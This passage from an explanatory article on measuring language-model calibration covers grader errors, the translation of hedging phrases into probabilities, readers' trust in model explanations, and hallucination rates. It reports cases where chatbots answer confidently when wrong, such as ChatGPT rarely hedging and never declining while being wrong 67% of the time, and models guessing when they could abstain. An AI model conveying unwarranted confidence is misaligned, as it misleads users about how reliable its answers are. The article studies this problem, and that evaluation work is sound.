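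Merrill and colleagues also found the reversal in COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data, but they chose those data because growth had ended abruptly in them. The measles data are better evidence of how common the problem is, since they cover 1,339 seasons in US states and territories, not selected for severity. However, the models received these series as unlabelled numbers. Adding one sentence that identified the numbers as data on a communicable disease shrank the correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08 among the 23 models in that comparison. Naming the country and start date for COVID-19 made the correlation positive, but naming the subject did not help with hyperinflation. The reversal is a reason to score the whole distribution, but it doesn't show that better models forecast worse in ordinary use.

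### Errors by automatic graders

All these measures except the total probability for rival answers need a grader to judge what is true. For free text, the grader is usually a program or another language model, and its mistakes can look like overprediction or overextremity. The table shows how a perfectly calibrated model that states 10% and 90% would appear when imperfect graders judge its answers.

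| Grader | Marked right at "10%" | Marked right at "90%" | Apparent a | Apparent b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10% | 90% | 0 | 1 |
| Rejects 42% of right answers, accepts no wrong ones | 5.8% | 52.2% | −1.35 | 0.65 |
| Rejects 10% of right answers, accepts 30% of wrong ones | 36% | 84% | +0.54 | 0.51 |

The grader in the second row has the error rates that Feng and colleagues measured for exact matching against reference answers. It makes a calibrated model appear overextreme and appear to overpredict. The last grader also makes the model appear overextreme, but makes it appear to underpredict.

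If the error rates are known, the evaluator can reverse their effect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a sample of the answers, and estimating from it the grader's sensitivity (the share of right answers it accepts) and specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects). Then

true rate = (marked rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

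In the last row, 36% becomes (0.36 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 10%. Applying the formula in each bin corrects the whole curve only if the grader's error rates are the same in every bin. Unusual wording or outdated reference answers could make errors more common in some bins than in others, so the human-labelled sample should include answers from every bin.

Feng and colleagues show exactly how such mistakes affect a comparison between two sets of probabilities, p and q, for the same n answers. With s for the grader's mark and y for the human one, the difference between their Brier scores changes by

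−(2/n) × Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)(sᵢ − yᵢ).

A grading mistake has no effect where p and q are equal. Where they differ, rejecting a right answer gives the lower probability a better score. In one example, a model stated 100% for a correct answer and a correction reduced this to 72%. Exact matching rejected the answer, so the correction scored better. A grader that errs mostly by rejecting right answers therefore gives better scores to methods that lower confidence, which explains the harmful adjustments described in the previous section.

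Feng and colleagues also built a grader that looks up evidence using only the question, so the answer can't influence the search. A language model then fills in a fixed form that a program scores. On 384 answers that people had marked right or wrong, the grader's error on right answers and its error on wrong answers averaged 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best of eight older graders. The new grader rejected far fewer right answers than the other language-model judges, but accepted more wrong ones than the strictest of them. Its advantage in average error disappeared when GPT-6.1 Terra did the judging instead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All the answers were short facts, so the result may not extend to biographies or advice.

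### Matching the measure to the output

| Output | What to collect | Outcome | Sign of overprediction | Sign of overextremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | Stated probability | Right or wrong, with a human check of the grader | Positive mean gap | b below 1, if replies cover the scale |
| Short answer, repeated | Share of replies with the same meaning | Right or wrong | Share above accuracy, which says nothing about stated probabilities | Unclear, since it depends on temperature |
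| Answer with possible rivals | Separate probability for each rival | Which answer is right | Average total above 100% | b below 1 over all the rivals |
| Long factual text | Probability for each claim, before filtering | Supported or not | a below 0 for "this claim is supported" | b below 1 |
| Answer with partial credit | Distribution over scores | Graded score | Expected score above actual score | Scores outside the likely range too often |
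| List of all solutions | Probability that the list is complete | Complete or not | Positive mean gap | b below 1, if some lists are complete |
| Quantity | Five quantiles, scored with CRPS | Actual value | Values below every quantile too often | Values outside the range too often, on both sides |

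## Confidence conveyed without a number

Most chatbot replies contain no probability. Ulmer and colleagues describe a test from March 2025 in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots extracts from news articles and asked for details such as the headline and publisher. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, used a hedge such as "it's possible" in only 7.5% of its replies, and never declined to answer. Users could judge how far to trust a reply only from its wording and from the fact that ChatGPT had answered at all.

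When a model conveys confidence without a number, an evaluator can measure it by translating the model's phrases into probabilities, asking readers how likely they think the answer is to be right, or counting how often the model answers when it could have declined.

### A fixed table of phrases

The simplest translation is a table that assigns a probability to each expression of confidence, such as 75% for "likely". The evaluator can then fit a and b as before, but a mistake in the table looks like a mistake by the model.

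Suppose a model uses four phrases, and the statements it uses them with come true 10, 25, 75 and 90% of the time, respectively. Here are three tables an evaluator might use.

| Phrase | Came true | Table 1 | Table 2 | Table 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 10% | 10% | 14% | 4% |
| Unlikely | 25% | 25% | 33% | 16% |
| Likely | 75% | 75% | 82% | 84% |
| Very likely | 90% | 90% | 93% | 96% |
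| Fitted a | | 0 | −0.41 | 0 |
| Fitted b | | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

The model's replies are the same in every column. The model is perfectly calibrated under Table 1, overpredicts under Table 2, and is overextreme under Table 3. Tables 2 and 3 differ by only two points on "likely", so the difference in diagnosis comes mostly from their values for the negative phrases.

No table for converting phrases to probabilities is right for every reader or topic. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17 to 89%. People also take a phrase to mean a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are serious. In one study, people took "possible" to mean a higher chance for deafness than for insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common.

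### Models rate the phrases higher than people do

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 probability phrases, ten times per phrase. They compared the replies with averages that Mosteller and Youtz compiled from 20 studies of people. The models put the phrases in the same order as people did. They agreed with people on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but rated the other phrases higher. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The gap may be slightly wider for negative phrases such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, but the evidence for this was weak.

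This doesn't mean the models are overconfident. If a model writes "possible" when it puts the probability at 51%, and a reader takes the word to mean 37%, the reader's number is lower than the model's. Petridis and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant that calls side effects "unlikely" and leaves the patient more reassured than its own estimate justifies.

The study also shows how converting words to probabilities with a table taken from people can create underprediction. People's average values for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, while the models' add up to about 96%. Suppose a model uses the two words equally often, and "likely" statements come true as often as "unlikely" ones fail. Half the statements are then true, but the average probability is 42.5% with the human table, a mean gap of −7.5 points, and about 48% with the models' table, a gap of about −2 points. Asking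 about the denial of each hypothesis would not reverse the sign of the gap, because the model would swap the two words and the total would stay the same. The result would look like a habit of disagreeing to an evaluator who used the paired wordings recommended earlier.

The right table depends on the question. A table based on people's ratings shows what readers would understand, while one based on the model's own ratings shows whether its words, as it interprets them, match outcomes. The second use assumes that the model chooses words by the same scale it uses to interpret them. Petridis and colleagues tested this by giving each model a number, asking for a phrase, and then separately asking what number the phrase meant. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For four smaller models the average difference was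 between 26 and 28 points, worse than the 25 a model would get by always answering 50, so a table made from their ratings would not describe how they use words.

The phrases in this study had no context. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave the same phrase a higher number when it was attached to a statement they treated as true. If an evaluator uses a language model to turn hedges into numbers in context, the numbers may therefore reflect that model's knowledge of the answers as well as the hedges. The hedges would then seem to separate true statements from false ones better than they do for a reader.

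### A distribution for each phrase

Wang, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, replace the single number with a range of meanings. Their method has four steps.

1. Give each phrase a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the scale from 0 to 100%. The curve can come from a survey of how people understand the phrase, or from a language model.
2. Divide the scale into 100 bins and spread each reply over them according to its phrase's curve. A reply of "maybe" counts a little in many bins.
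3. In each bin, calculate the observed rate as a weighted average of the outcomes:

   observed rate in bin m = Σ wₙₘyₙ / Σ wₙₘ,

   where wₙₘ is the probability that the phrase in reply n falls in bin m. These rates form a smooth calibration curve, and the expected calibration error (ECE) follows from it as usual.
4. To correct the model, calculate how much the ECE would change if one phrase replaced another. Then search for the set of replacements that reduces the error most without changing the overall mix of phrases too much. The result might be to change 30% of uses of "likely" to "maybe".

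The correction is in words, so a person can follow it. Wang and colleagues applied the method to 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports, using the more detailed CT scan as the outcome. For edema, a build-up of fluid, the suggested correction was for radiologists to replace "present" and "likely" with "may".

The smooth curve makes it harder to separate the two errors, because the spread of a phrase's meanings can look like overextremity. Suppose a model only writes "maybe", and its statements come true half the time. Wang and colleagues suggest a symmetrical curve centred on 50% for this word. Every bin then contains the same mix of outcomes, so the observed rate is 50% in every bin and the calibration curve is flat. The ECE is 0.19, whereas a fixed table with "maybe" at 50% would give zero. The error is real for a reader who takes "maybe" to mean 20%, but the model has not exaggerated.

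When several phrases are used, each point on the curve averages their outcome rates, so the curve still tends to be too flat. Wang and colleagues found that radiologists were generally underconfident when they expressed low certainty and overconfident when they expressed high certainty. This is overextremity, but the method would produce some of it even for radiologists whose phrases were right on average. A safer way to estimate b is to use the average of each phrase's distribution, then repeat the fit with other plausible values.

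Wang and colleagues used such averages to compare phrases with stated probabilities. Three models answered science questions and questions that invite common misconceptions, and gave their confidence either as a number or as one of 12 phrases.

| ECE | Science, number | Science, phrase | Misconceptions, number | Misconceptions, phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
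| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

Phrases had lower error than numbers every time. But GPT-4o had supplied both the phrases and the probabilities they stood for, and phrases whose probabilities came from a survey of people worked less well. Some of the advantage therefore came from GPT-4o's list of probabilities. Readers don't have that list, so they might not see the same improvement.

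### What readers believe

Asking readers for probabilities avoids the need for a table. For *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) recruited 301 people in the United States. Each person saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and usually its explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from many school and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

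The researchers compared the readers' probabilities with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from token probabilities and did not show to the readers. One group of readers saw the models' default explanations. Another saw versions that opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The last column of the table covers only cases where this wording happened to match the model's internal confidence.

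| | Internal confidence | Readers, default explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2, ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini, ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5, AUROC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, AUROC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini, AUROC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Readers given the models' default explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' token probabilities separated them fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, most of the readers' error was overconfidence in the model. Readers who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly did no better than the others.

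Matching the wording to the internal confidence helped, but the table somewhat overstates the benefit because Steyvers and colleagues chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to give the best results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the ECE averaged 0.203 and the AUROC averaged 0.649 over all the cut-offs they tried, which is still better than the default explanations.

Readers also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. The extra text raised readers' confidence but didn't help them separate right answers from wrong ones, since the average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements. This is closer to overprediction of "this answer is right" than to overextremity.

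An evaluator can fit a and b to readers' probabilities, but the results depend on the readers as well as the model. Readers who tend to choose extreme numbers will lower b regardless of the text. If the same readers judge replies from several models, their habits affect every model's results, so differences between the models are easier to attribute to the replies.

The choice of questions also affects whether readers overestimate the model. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions to cover the range of internal confidence evenly, so their sample contained more doubtful answers than a random sample would. GPT-4o mini was right on 63% of the selected trivia questions but 85% of the 5,000 from which they came. The readers' ECE was 0.165, so their average confidence was at most 16.5 points above the model's accuracy. If they had been equally confident on a random sample, where accuracy was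 22 points higher, they would have underestimated the model.

### Answering instead of declining

A model that answers when it could write "I don't know" implies that its answer is worth having. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Their employer, the testing firm Artificial Analysis, released a revised version of the test in October 2026.

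The firm's "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted).

It measures the share of questions the model answered wrongly, out of all those it did not answer correctly. The firm also reports a net score, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals.

At the start of November, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the next lowest, at 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Carbon had the highest net score, at 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Fable 5.1 at 46. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, these figures are enough to estimate the results for Carbon and Fable 5.1.

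| | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Carbon but made far more mistakes. The hallucination rate and the net score also rank models differently. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but Argon had a lower hallucination rate, and Carbon led on the net score. Argon must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, or its net score would have been among the top three.

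A model can have a low rate without knowing much, since one that declined every question would score 0%. In September, on the earlier version of Artificial Analysis's test, the very small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%.

A hallucination rate doesn't measure calibration in the sense of a and b, although Jackson and colleagues describe their test as a measure of "knowledge calibration". Imagine two models that each have a 90% chance of being right on 50 questions and a 30% chance on another 50, and that would state these probabilities exactly if asked. Both have a = 0 and b = 1, and they differ only in how high the probability must be before they answer. The first model answers everything, gets about 40 questions wrong and has a hallucination rate of 100%. The second answers only the first 50, gets about five wrong and has a rate of about 9%.

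Overprediction and overextremity can each affect the rate, but the evaluator can't recover them from it. Suppose a model answers whenever its own log-odds of being right exceed a threshold T. Its least certain answers then have real log-odds of

a + bT.

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, the best threshold is 50%, where T = 0. A model that overpredicts will give some answers that are more likely to be wrong than right. Pure overextremity does no harm at this threshold, because it never moves a probability across 50%. If a wrong answer lost nine points, the best threshold would be 90%, and the overextreme Model A from earlier would give answers with only a 75% chance of being right. The rate therefore depends on a, b, the threshold and how much the model knows.

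The incentive to guess, described earlier, lowers the confidence threshold at which a model answers instead of declining. A model may guess because its probabilities are too high or because it answers even when they are low. To tell which, an evaluator has to ask for a probability on every question, including those the model declines.

### Words, abstention and numbers in one model

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* measured the gap between words and numbers by asking Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the same questions in three ways with its reasoning mode off. In a typical scenario, a stamp is in a yellow, white or black case, but not the black one, and the model is asked whether it is in the yellow one. The model should express uncertainty. A matching scenario also rules out the white case, so the answer is certainly yes.

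| How the model replied | What counted as uncertain | Wrongly certain, 300 uncertain scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Completed "The stamp…" | "might", "could" or similar | 14% |
| Answered or declined | "I don't know" | 27% |
| Rated its confidence from 1 to 5 | Any rating below 5 | 80% |

When the story did determine the answer, the model consistently expressed certainty in all three formats. It therefore distinguished the two kinds of scenario well in words but poorly in numbers.

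The researchers also looked for a cause inside the model and found 20 features, or patterns of internal activity, that pushed it towards words such as "might". They strengthened these features in cases where the model had been wrongly certain. This corrected 32 of 34 such replies in words and 30 of 82 in the abstention format, but only 1 of 241 numerical ratings. The features came from replies in words, so they should work best there, but the result suggests that the signal that leads the model to write "might" also influences whether it declines to answer, and has almost no effect on the number it gives.

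The 80% figure needs some caution because the prompt was ambiguous. It asked how confident the model was "about the answer to the yes/no question", but the model gave no answer before its rating. A 5 might have meant that it was certain the stamp was in the yellow case, or certain that nobody could tell. A 4 would have counted as uncertain, although it is hardly neutral when the chance is 50%. Asking for the probability that the stamp is in the yellow case would have removed the ambiguity, since the right reply is 50%. Also, none of the three percentages is a mean gap.

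### From numbers to ordinary conversation

These studies give little reason to expect a and b, estimated from stated probabilities, to describe a model's ordinary replies. Qwen3-4B looked much more overconfident in numbers than in words, and the three models tested by Wang and colleagues had larger errors with numbers than with phrases. But in both experiments, the researchers prompted the models to express uncertainty or to choose a phrase for it. Default explanations contain few hedges, and Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read them were often far too confident, so a model that uses "likely" well when asked to can still leave its users overconfident.

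The conversational setting also affects how a model expresses uncertainty. Ulmer and colleagues gave six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different role-plays. In a neutral setting, most models used only words, only numbers or neither. When a model played a citizen speaking to a monarch, it almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. Calibration varied widely between the role-plays, with an ECE of up to 44 points, so calibration measured with one prompt may not hold for another. Only 19% of the methods that Ulmer and colleagues surveyed consider hedges that fit naturally into the text.

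An evaluator can test whether the numeric results also hold for answers that state no number. The evaluator asks the model for the probability of each designated hypothesis. In a separate conversation, the evaluator asks about the same hypothesis as a user would, for example "Does this drug lower the activity of this gene?", without mentioning confidence. Readers then see the second reply and estimate the probability the model gives the hypothesis. Steyvers and colleagues asked a different question, which also let readers draw on their own view of the subject. The evaluator can then fit a and b to the readers' estimates and compare the results with those from the model's own numbers. If the slopes match but the readers' intercept is lower, for example, ordinary wording adds overprediction that the numeric test doesn't detect.
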